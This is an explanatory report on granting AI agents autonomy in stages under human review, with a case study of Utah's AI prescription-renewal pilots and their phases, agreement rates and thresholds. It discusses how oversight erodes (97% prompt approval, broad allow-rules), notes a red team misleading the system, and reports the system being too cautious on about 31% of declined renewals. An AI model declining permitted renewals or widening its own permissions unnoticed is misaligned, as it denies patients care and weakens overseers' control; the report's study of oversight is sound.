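# Expanding AI autonomy task by task under human oversight

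## What it means to expand an AI system's autonomy in steps

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts through other software. It can send an email, change a customer's record or make a payment, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. An organisation that uses an agent has to decide how much of a job to give it and how closely people will check the results. Expanding autonomy in steps means starting the agent on one narrow task under close review, then using good results to justify giving it broader work.

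An online shop might use an agent to handle customer complaints. At first the agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and drafts a refund, and an employee decides whether to send it. After some good months the shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to $50 by itself, and later lets it cancel orders too. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) describes a similar sequence for business software, in which the agent first observes, then drafts, then prepares actions for a person to approve, then executes low-risk or reversible actions within a policy and a budget, and only then runs high-impact work. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments as actions that people should oversee until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. The guide doesn't specify how much confidence is needed or in what exactly,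 and those are the hard questions. Utah's pilots of AI prescription renewal follow the same pattern with far higher stakes.

### Two ways for autonomy to grow

When the shop stops requiring an employee to approve the agent's refunds under $50, the agent does the same task with less review. When the shop lets the agent cancel orders, it adds an adjacent task, one that resembles the agent's existing work but differs in its inputs, its actions, the people it affects or the harm it can do. People tend to call both changes "more autonomy", but the shop can make either one without the other. It could let the agent cancel orders while an employee approves every cancellation, or drop all review of refunds without letting the agent cancel orders.

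Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, makes the same distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework separates an agent's "action-space", the range of actions the organisation permits, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide when and how to act. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an extreme case of an agent that has a great deal of autonomy but can do almost nothing with it. The agent runs all day in the background, unsupervised, and its only tool is a calculator.

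The risks differ as well. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a week and gets 20 wrong, and the employee who reads every draft catches 16 of those, so four bad refunds go out. Without the employee, all 20 would go out, and at $30 each the weekly loss would rise from $120 to $600. The shop can estimate this loss before it decides, because months of review have given it a fair idea of the error rate.

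The shop has no such figure for cancellations. An agent that is very good at reading complaints about broken mugs may still cancel a whole order when the customer wanted to drop one item, and nothing in the refund record would show that. The harm is also different, because a wrong refund costs the shop $30, while a customer whose order is wrongly cancelled may lose the last item in stock. Having an employee review every cancellation helps, though the employee is also new to the ways this task goes wrong.

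If the shop makes both changes in the same week and complaints go up, it will have trouble telling which change caused the increase. That alone is a decent reason to make them one at a time.

### Capability, permission and autonomy

In this report, capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone allows it to. Permission is what the organisation allows the system to do, and under what supervision. Autonomy is how far the system acts without a person deciding or approving each action. Operating limits are the written conditions on a permission, such as the $50 cap and the list of cases the agent must pass to a person.

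Definitions of autonomy differ. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), treats autonomy as a capability, the capacity to operate without external guidance. Feng and his co-authors define it instead as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. On their definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. This definition better suits decisions about supervision, because an organisation can choose how much to supervise an agent.

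Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, asks for current evidence that justifies letting an agent act, in addition to capability and technical access. Shajari points out that trusted employees often hold back from something they are able and formally entitled to do, because the circumstances look wrong or a professional duty forbids it. Supervision, reputation and the prospect of losing the job reinforce this restraint. An organisation cannot assume that software will hold back in the same way.

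That evidence can become outdated even if the agent doesn't change. In Shajari's main example, an organisation has approved a trading agent on the assumption of normal markets, and then the markets break down. The model, tools and passwords are unchanged, but the organisation no longer has good reason to let the agent trade alone. It may need to limit the agent to smaller positions, require human approval, or restrict it to giving advice. Shajari built and tested the scheme only on simulated trading, so the tests show that the mechanism runs but give little evidence of whether it would prevent harm in a real business.

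His formal model also implies that permissions can't all be ranked on a single scale, because they vary along many dimensions. If the shop raises the refund cap from $50 to $100 but brings back approval for first-time customers, it widens the permission in one dimension and narrows it in another, so the new permission is neither broader nor narrower than the old one.

### Five roles for the person

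Ladders of autonomy levels are still useful as shorthand. Feng and colleagues propose five levels, each describing the role left to the user. The table lists them and shows what each would mean for the refund agent.

| Level and user's role | How the work divides | Controls the user needs | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Invocation or approval before any action | The employee handles the complaint and asks the agent for a draft |
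| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and both do tasks | A way to take over, and a shared view of progress | Agent and employee split the queue; the employee can edit or take over any case |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise or preferences | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | The agent asks how generous to be with a late parcel, then finishes the case |
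| 4. Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles, failures and consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | The agent issues refunds up to $50 and asks about larger ones |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | Activity logs and an emergency off switch | The agent issues every refund; the employee reads the log |

Many businesses want to deploy AI at the fourth level, which Feng and colleagues think suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They leave open how to keep a disengaged user at this level from approving everything without looking.

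A level describes a task in a particular set-up, so applying it to a whole product is misleading. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used products, using public documents and, in a few cases, developers' comments. ChatGPT Agent spanned levels 2 to 4. Platforms for businesses to build their own agents were at levels 1 to 2 while someone was designing the agent, but often at levels 3 to 5 once it was running and a new email or a database change could trigger it. HubSpot's agent builder required approval for actions by default, but agents that started automatically could run in the background without it. A manager who saw only the design stage might be quite wrong about how the agent ran afterwards.

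Some designs therefore assign autonomy by skill or class of task. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) give each skill its own level, from full review of every output to a tier where a person steps in only for exceptions. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants levels for each class of task and revokes them when results get worse. Described this way, the shop's agent is at level 4 for refunds and perhaps level 1 for cancellations.

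### Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

Feng and his co-authors already insist that autonomy is a design choice. What their levels lack, according to Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, is a procedure for assessing the agent's abilities and for weighing what could happen at each level. Zheng and most of his co-authors work at ExxonMobil's technology company, and they use two scales where Feng's group uses one. C1 to C5 grade capability, from a model that recognises patterns to a system that could run an operation by itself. A1 to A5 grade what the organisation allows:

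- A1, "hands on": the agent does a bounded task when a person calls it.
- A2, "instructions on": the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- A3, "eyes on": the agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way back or some other mitigation.
- A4, "mind on": people set goals and constraints beforehand and do not approve individual steps.
- A5, "mind off": people set policy, and the agent decides and acts within it.

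Assessors first grade the agent's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have, so a C3 agent can go no higher than A3. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, lower the level until it is. If even A1 carries too much risk, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it.

Both of the paper's worked cases ended one level below the ceiling. A system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data graded C4, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt downstream data. An assistant for oil-field engineers, who go through about 20,000 field reports a year, graded C3 and runs at A2, where it only gives advice. The company had less latitude in that case because a badly sized piece of equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well. The cases show that a large firm can use the scheme to reach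 a decision, but not that the decisions were good, since the paper reports no error rates or incidents at the chosen levels or any other.

The two frameworks differ in practice when a better model comes out. Suppose the shop upgrades its agent and the grade goes from C3 to C4. On the two-scale scheme, the ceiling rises but the permission stays the same until someone decides to change it. Feng's levels let the shop follow the same rule but do less to enforce it. Feng and colleagues sketch a test that gives the agent more and more human help until it passes some success threshold, then assigns a level based on the least help it needed. The result is useful, but it measures how much supervision the agent can do without, which is closer to capability than to anything the shop has decided.

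Refunds are an awkward fit for A3 because IMDA counts payments among irreversible actions, and getting $50 back from a customer is harder than sending it. The cap substitutes for reversibility by limiting the loss from any one mistake.

### Three kinds of review

Under review before action, a person checks each output before it takes effect. At the shop, an employee reads 1,000 drafts a week. At two minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, most of a full-time job. The review stops 16 of the 20 bad refunds. It also records the agreement rate, which is how often the employee would have made the same decision as the agent.

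Review after action means the refund goes out at once and the employee checks it later. If the employee still reads all 1,000, the shop saves no labour. The customer gets the money sooner, and the employee still finds 16 bad refunds, but now the shop has to recover $480 or write it off. The protection this review offers depends on whether the shop can undo the action, so it suits changing an address in a customer record far better than cancelling an order for the last item in stock.

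In sampled review, a person checks only a chosen fraction of cases. Checking one refund in ten takes a little over three hours a week. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of the week's 20 errors, and the employee would probably spot one or both, but the other 18 would go through unseen. Sampling is a good way to estimate an error rate, but it stops few individual errors. A shop that moves from full review to a 10% sample gives up most of its protection, even if the manager's reports look much the same.

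The timing and coverage of review are separate choices, so the shop can mix them. For example, a person could approve everything over $50 beforehand and check a random tenth of the rest afterwards. *Soei* proposes a similar mix for code. At its middle level, the person looks only at work containing claims that the system could not verify or that are disputed. One level up, the person samples audits.

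### Why go in steps at all

Full review takes a lot of time, as the 33 hours show, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. Review also becomes less reliable with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw, and that testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up. Anthropic had a reason to stress the failings of manual review, because it was arguing for replacing it with its own automated check, which is now the default for many users. Still, most prompts concern routine commands, and people probably read the five-hundredth less carefully than the first.

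Broad permission on the first day has no evidence behind it, because tests before launch do not include the shop's actual customers. Starting with narrow permission under review limits the damage while the shop collects results. It also lets the shop set a promotion threshold, the result the agent must reach before its permission widens.

A fair objection to expanding autonomy in steps is that it wastes useful ability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argued that people were giving its models less autonomy than the models could handle. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest coding tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Expanding autonomy slowly is probably wasteful for a coding task that someone will test anyway. The objection is weaker where errors stay hidden or harm people outside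 the company.

In the same data, users gave the agent more permission as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to around 9%, so users had not simply stopped watching. But their trust grew through use, with no written threshold for when more permission was justified.

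The main worry about expanding autonomy in steps is that many small steps can add up to a change nobody approved. If the shop raises its $50 cap by half six times, the agent can issue refunds of up to about $570, though no manager ever agreed to more than a 50% increase. Something similar has happened with Claude Code, where users can write rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had rules such as one letting any Python program run, which probably felt like a small convenience but which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Weber and Taneja require a recorded human authorisation for each promotion, which would stop a step from happening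 unnoticed but would not make anyone review the total change.

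## A staged expansion on record: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Since December 2025 an AI system has handled prescription renewals in Utah, at first with a physician checking every one. The state has published the contract, some of the results and its correspondence with critics, so readers can follow the decision from the original terms to the end of the first year.

The state body in charge is the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which Utah's legislature created in 2024. Together with the agency that regulates an industry, the Office can set a rule aside for one company, for a limited time and on written conditions, but it cannot rewrite the rule. Doctronic was the first company to get this relief for prescriptions. The start-up has run a free medical chatbot since 2023 and sells video visits with human physicians for $39. The terms are in the Office's *Draft Agreement Between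 the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed on 23 and 24 October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January.

Under the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing won't pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a renewal, as long as the company follows the terms. The same protection covers the physician whose name goes on the prescription. Patients keep their right to sue. Utah can waive only its own rules, but the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

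### What the system may do

Doctronic's system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on an approved list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, which the law restricts because of the risk of abuse. After a limited number of refills, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

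To renew a prescription, the patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the label, matches the name, and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a database of filled prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about the reason for the drug, its effectiveness, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal.

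If they don't, it must pass the case to a physician licensed in Utah. The agreement requires this when a case is too complex or falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts (such as when Surescripts shows a newer dose), or when the patient may be having a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a physician. A patient whose identity or prescription the software can't confirm is refused and given an email address for technical support.

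Much of the program's safety comes from limiting the list of drugs the system can renew. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and outside clinicians had several riskier drugs removed before launch. The monitoring exclusion is looser than it sounds, because the original list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the memorandum proposes that patients should have current laboratory values on file before the system renews either drug.

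### Three phases of review

The agreement sets out three phases:

- In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and review performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

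The task stays the same throughout, but the review changes. In the first phase, physicians review each decision before the system acts, and in the second, they review it afterward. In both phases, they judge whether the decision was clinically appropriate and how well the system took the patient's history, screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. After that, only a sample of decisions is reviewed.

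Some press accounts differ. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the system could approve some renewals without a physician's sign-off, although every renewal still needed one at the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a review of a 10% sample. At that rate, no physician would ever look at about 900 of 1,000 cases.

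The agreement also names benchmarks for each phase. In phase one they are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, the agreement rate between the AI and the physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no target for any of them, so nobody could tell from it whether, for example, an 85% agreement rate with physicians would be a pass. The approval rate is also a strange benchmark, because a system can raise it by approving prescriptions it shouldn't.

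So the signed text has no promotion threshold in the sense used here, because the system advances based on the number of patients. State officials have since described a stricter rule, in which Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one and the Office must approve the move to phase two. This is better than a patient count alone, but it leaves the standard to the judgement of whichever officials are in charge when the company applies.

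### Reports and ways out

Every month Doctronic must report how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each group. Separate rates are useful because a system that approved almost everything could have a high combined rate while getting most of its few denials wrong. The reports must also include complaints, any harm the company learns of, trends its physicians have noticed, and extracts from a random sample of cases. A final report is due within 30 days of the end of the term.

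Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the Office can ask for a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan isn't good enough. The agreement includes no automatic rollback from phase two to phase one. The Office could order one, because it can prescribe further safeguards and amend the protocol in writing, but it isn't required to do so at any particular level of error.

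The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's first public update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, came after about three months. By then, the Office had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to break the system found potential weaknesses when users deliberately misled it. The Office judged that the guardrails substantially limited the danger to ordinary users, and that hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet because most measures of benefit were due in later phases.

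### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after the system went live. They also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

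Doctronic's proposal, by contrast, had described a routine refill as a lower-risk encounter that could be regulated more lightly, and pointed out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both descriptions are probably true of many renewals. A clinic may well approve a refill in seconds, but the Board argues that it should take longer. The consumer group Public Citizen sided with the Board in May in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). The American College of Physicians also wrote to the Board's chair, objecting to any plan for an AI system to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

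The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the Office and the licensing division wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. A physician was still approving every renewal, they said, and the Office could change or cancel the pilot whenever it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the Board to review the agreement rates and help assess future proposals. They also reminded the members that the Board's role is advisory and that letters like theirs should result from public meetings.

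The state had the better argument on whether to suspend the program in April. A physician was approving every renewal, so suspension would have prevented little harm. But the Board was objecting to the whole plan, and full review in phase one does not justify phases two and three. The promise to act on missed benchmarks was also weak, because the benchmarks had no numbers.

The Board's complaint about consultation is harder to dismiss. The state didn't consult the Board, which advises it on licensing physicians, in the roughly two months between the signatures and the launch. The Board now has a working group on AI, which the Office consults on new clinical proposals before approving them.

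### What the physicians' reviews found

In May the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory work. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the system's decisions not to renew and thought it was too cautious in the other 31%.

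A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that the share of renewals judged appropriate rises from 91% to 97% if it includes those accepted by either physician.

Applied to 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows:

| The system's decision | Requests | Physicians' view |
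|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 720 | First physician agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on about 65; neither physician accepted about 22 |
| Decline and pass to a physician | 280 | Physician agreed with about 193 and thought about 87 too cautious |

On the stricter count, physicians and the system agreed on about 848 of the 1,000. In most of the remainder, the system was too careful, which delays the patient somewhat. The 65 renewals matter more, because without review before action they would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

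The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician saw only cases that the first had declined to approve, so a second opinion could raise the figure but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed some of the approvals, they would presumably have questioned a few. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That would be reassuring, but the slides give no figure for how often reviewers agreed with each other.

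The result also calls for caution because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Neither news report gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

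The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce that caution. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the published agreement rates will apply to the version before the tuning.

### How the state changed the pilot

The kidney example resembles a problem the Office discussed in its 6 May memorandum. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a physician's note to stop a drug. In the memorandum, the Office considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record.

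The Office argued against a strict requirement because much ordinary prescribing happens without a full record. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the last quantity dispensed, and telehealth companies often renew drugs for patients whose records they can't see. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude the people the pilot could help most. The best reply, which the memorandum also gives, is that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them, whereas Doctronic's system has only a text conversation. The pilot also covers chronic illness, for which a long record is most useful.

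The Office chose a softer rule. On a first or second visit, Doctronic would recommend that the patient share their record or book a free video appointment, and would write down the reason if the patient refused. One argument for this rule was that a physician already reviews every renewal in phase one. That argument no longer applies once a drug moves to phase two, so the Office would have good reason to reconsider the rule then.

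The memorandum also proposed tighter rules for particular drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, would come off the list. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the system would ask about bleeding, symptoms of a stroke-like bleed in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would require a blood test on file and a physician visit at about three months. The Office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying a damages cap that could be as low as $200.

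By autumn, some of this had become policy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of 24 October 2026, reports that the state had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, from Doctronic's list. Participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The page's short list of contract changes doesn't mention the blood-thinner questions or the laboratory tests. An independent evaluation had also begun, according to the state's slides.

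The most important amendment moves each medication group to phase two separately, once the system has handled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Office approves. Originally, the whole list would have moved together after 250 cases. If blood thinners make up 2% of requests, physicians will see 250 blood-thinner renewals before the system begins sending them out by itself, instead of about five under the old rule.

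The new rule also takes much longer. Doctronic's original list sorts drugs into nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the medication groups match those classes, physicians must review 2,250 prescriptions, 250 per group, before the entire list reaches phase two. How much 250 cases can prove about a group depends on how rare the dangerous errors are.

A risky drug can still advance on the record of safe drugs in its group. Flecainide was in the cardiovascular class with amlodipine and lisinopril, two very common blood pressure tablets. If it had stayed on the list, and if the groups follow the classes, 250 renewals, almost all for blood pressure tablets, could have moved flecainide to the next stage too.

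The unit of counting also changed. The unit in the signed agreement is patients, while the FAQ gives both the old and the new rule in prescriptions. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return immediately for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from considerably fewer than 250 people.

### Legion Health gets numbers

Utah made its second agreement of this kind with Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that uses AI. Its system may renew non-controlled drugs, such as common treatments for depression and anxiety, for patients who are stable on them. It may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The system must immediately pass the patient to a clinician if the patient asks or shows signs of suicidal thinking, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

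Legion's phases closely follow Doctronic's, but this time the state set promotion thresholds. A physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the agreement rate must be above 98%, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must be above 99%. After that, reviewers check a random sample each month. If every reviewed request counts, Legion can have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

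Doctronic's system would have failed this test. At a 91% agreement rate, physicians would disagree with about 22 of every 250 recommended renewals, and even at the more generous 97%, they would disagree with seven or eight. The comparison is rough, because the two companies' physicians may not count disagreements in the same way. Legion's job is also easier in one respect, since it renews a narrow group of drugs, while Doctronic's list ranges from asthma inhalers to blood thinners. Still, there's no obvious reason to judge wrong renewals of heart drugs by a vaguer standard than wrong renewals of antidepressants.

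The state's pages on Legion, including the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, justify the pilot by the shortage of mental health providers and by its narrow scope. They don't argue that Doctronic's good results led to Legion's agreement. Those results would be weak evidence about Legion's software, which is a different product from a different company.

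### From renewing drugs to diagnosing patients

By October 2026 the Office's FAQ covered three more companies. August AI is allowed to renew prescriptions under the same general pattern as Doctronic and Legion. The other two go beyond renewals with what the state calls care pathway pilots, in which an AI system assesses a patient and recommends treatment.

Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin. Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that Nolla's pilot is the first in Utah in which an AI system can issue an initial prescription. The system must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. It can't prescribe oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne treatment. Expect Fitness may screen symptoms, assess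 patients and deliver conservative physical therapy exercises through its app.

| Company | Task | Review before action | Result needed to advance | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 common drugs | Every renewal, until 250 prescriptions in a medication group | Approval by the Office; no published number | Every decision for a period, then 5 to 10% a month |
| Legion Health | Renewing some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Above 98% agreement, then above 99% | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly random sample |
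| August AI | Renewing listed drugs | Every refill in the first phase | Benchmarks in its own agreement | Not given in the FAQ |
| Nolla Health | Diagnosing and treating mild acne | Every prescription, by two physicians | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases | Weekly, then at least 10% a month |
| Expect Fitness | Assessment and physical therapy exercises | Human oversight at launch | No figure specific to physical therapy | Not given separately |

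Nolla's required agreement rate is lower than Legion's, even though the state accepts that starting a treatment carries more responsibility than continuing one. In 250 cases, 95% would allow twelve disagreements, compared with four for Legion. This may be reasonable, because the wrong acne cream usually does little lasting harm and two physicians have to approve each prescription instead of one. Nolla must also have no missed hard stops, meaning it never treats a patient it should have blocked. This is a good addition, because an agreement rate gives a prescription for a pregnant patient the same weight as a minor disagreement over two similar creams.

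The care pathway terms also supply the rollback rule missing from Doctronic's agreement. A severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and it returns the whole system to full physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's year of relief only when its product becomes available to customers. Doctronic's year began at signing, so the company used part of it before treating anyone.

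The state also now requires more evidence before launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of its system in urgent-care visits, a different task from renewals. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants now provide a working demonstration that the Office can test and try to break. If the product uses generative AI, they also provide the test cases from their own attempts to break it. Clinicians outside the Office review the clinical plan, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision. For future proposals, the Office will add technical and clinical checks by approved third parties. Nearly all of this tests the plan and the software, and evidence about real patients comes only after launch, from the physicians' reviews.

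Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who is on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, has warned about scope creep, although she regards most of the drugs on Doctronic's list as low risk. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports her concern that people say yes to one use of AI and soon find they have admitted far more of it than they originally envisioned. As a safeguard, Utah limits each agreement to one named company, one product and one set of tasks, and starts every prescribing pilot under full review. This prevents one company from inheriting another's permission, but it makes nobody responsible for deciding how much AI prescribing Utah should have in total, and the state's slides for the Board mention about 40 new proposals.

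### The end of Doctronic's first year

Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic's system was still in phase one after seven months. The FAQ of 24 October describes the conditions for moving a medication group to phase two but doesn't report that any group has moved. So, on the public record, the state allowed another company's system to diagnose acne before Doctronic's system, the first in the programme, had sent a prescription to a pharmacy without a physician's approval.

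Nolla's system also begins with physicians approving everything, so this is less reckless than it may sound. As a result, Utah's pilots have so far widened the range of tasks far more than they have reduced review. The state has learned a fair amount about how often physicians agree with an AI system when they check its work beforehand, but it has not yet published anything on what happens when they stop checking beforehand.

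The twelve months ended at about the date of that FAQ. The agreement allowed Doctronic to request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before the end, and required the Office to answer before the term expired. The FAQ gives the limit as two extensions. According to the FAQ, the pilot doesn't renew automatically, and the Office decides whether it continues. The FAQ doesn't state whether Doctronic had applied for an extension or what the Office had decided. Without an extension, the relief ends and the ordinary rules on who may authorise a prescription apply to Doctronic again.

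## Setting limits and records before the system starts

Utah put Doctronic's drug list and the triggers for passing a case to a physician into a signed agreement before the first patient used the system. Most organisations have no regulator to make them do this. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) complain in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that teams bury such decisions in prompts, tool definitions and scripts. A shop that works this way may learn the real limits on its refund agent only by reading code after something has gone wrong.

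### Deciding whether to use an agent at all

The first document that Arora and colleagues propose is an Agency Justification Record, which a team completes before it chooses a design. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

1. Nobody can fix the steps, or their order, in advance.
2. The work depends on free text or ambiguous information that fixed rules handle badly.
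3. The task involves checking or changing things in other systems, beyond producing text.
4. People can tell along the way whether the work is going badly, before it does harm.
5. The team can limit the harm, for instance with approvals or reversible actions, and can specify those limits before launch.
6. The team can name in advance how much better than the existing method the agent must be, and how it will measure this.

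A task is unsuitable for an agent, however many criteria it meets, if a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, if nobody can verify the outcomes, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. Wanting several agents because the design looks tidy is also a reason to refuse.

The paper gives two invented examples, one of an agent that is rejected and one of an agent that is approved. The rejected agent would read proposed changes to a company's software and comment on their style. It does well on the fourth and fifth criteria because a developer checks each comment before it appears. But the steps are predictable, the rules are explicit, the agent only has to read one code repository, and the likely gain is small, so the team should use a language model with a fixed prompt instead. The approved agent coordinates hospital discharges, which means reconciling medication lists, clinical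 notes, insurers' portals and outpatient bookings. Its team commits to cutting discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients.

It's a little odd that a hospital discharge is allowed despite the ban on high-stakes actions. Presumably it's allowed because a clinician signs every discharge order and the agent never can. That reading is sensible but leaves a large loophole, since a team that wants an agent can nearly always add an approval step and declare the risk bounded. Arora and colleagues developed the record with two experienced practitioners but have not yet tested it in real organisations, so nobody knows how often it would stop a team that had already decided to use an agent. The sixth criterion is probably the most useful because it can later show that the team was wrong.

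Suppose 600 of the shop's 1,000 weekly refund requests are for parcels the carrier has marked as lost. A few lines of ordinary code could refund those without any risk of misreading the customer. The only reason to use an agent would then be the other 400 requests, in which people describe broken mugs and missing parts in their own words. The shop might require the agent to halve the average wait for those customers within three months, with no more wrong refunds than employees make now.

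### Writing the operating limits

Engineers of driverless cars set limits using an established model, the operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including restrictions on weather, place and time of day. According to the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the developer then has to show that the car drives safely within these conditions and detects when they no longer hold. At that point the car must hand control to a human driver or reach a safe state by itself. The developer may have to narrow the conditions if it can't show that the car is safe enough.

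The European Commission's regulation also requires the car to anticipate leaving its limits, so it must detect fog before driving into it. When the car reaches a limit, it must stop safely and warn the operator, if there is one. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. A refund agent that reaches a limit should likewise stop work on the case, pass on what it has found, and leave the case alone until a person returns it.

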